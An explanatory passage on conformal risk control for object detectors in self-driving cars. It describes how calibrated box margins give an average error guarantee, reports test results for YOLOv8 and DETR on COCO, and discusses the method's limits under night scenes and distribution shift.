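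Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, start from the detector's errors on labelled images. Their method enlarges every box by a margin chosen to keep the average error below a limit α. Let the loss for an image be the share of its objects that the enlarged boxes fail to cover completely. With n calibration images, the method takes the smallest margin for which

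(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 images and α = 5%, the total loss must be at most 4. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 5%, whatever the detector's architecture. The full method also sets the confidence threshold and can output several possible labels for an object. On the road, the vehicle only applies the stored settings, which takes almost no time.

Andéol and colleagues tested the detectors YOLOv8 and DETR on COCO photographs, using 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing. For DETR at α = 5%, the best settings enlarged the boxes by 58% on average when the loss required complete coverage, and by 6% when it counted only the uncovered area. The measured losses were 4.9% and 5.1%. To avoid missing objects, the method kept at least 19 boxes per image on average, whereas the COCO images in the earlier YOLO experiment contained about five objects each. Many of the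 extra boxes are presumably false or duplicate detections, which could cause needless braking.

This guarantee concerns the true position of the object, unlike a robustness certificate. Enlarging the box also makes distance estimates like those in the previous section more cautious. If a box covers the whole pedestrian, its lower edge is at or below the pedestrian's feet, so on a flat road the estimated distance is never too long.

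But the guarantee is an average over images. If 4% of images show unlit roads at night, the detector could miss every pedestrian in them and still meet a 5% limit. The method also assumes that calibration and road images are independent draws from the same distribution. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that their own test may violate this assumption, because they calibrated on COCO's validation images, which may have influenced how the detectors were developed. Driving violates it too, because successive camera frames are not independent, and fog or a new city changes the distribution. The stored margin stays the same when conditions change, even if the detector's errors grow.
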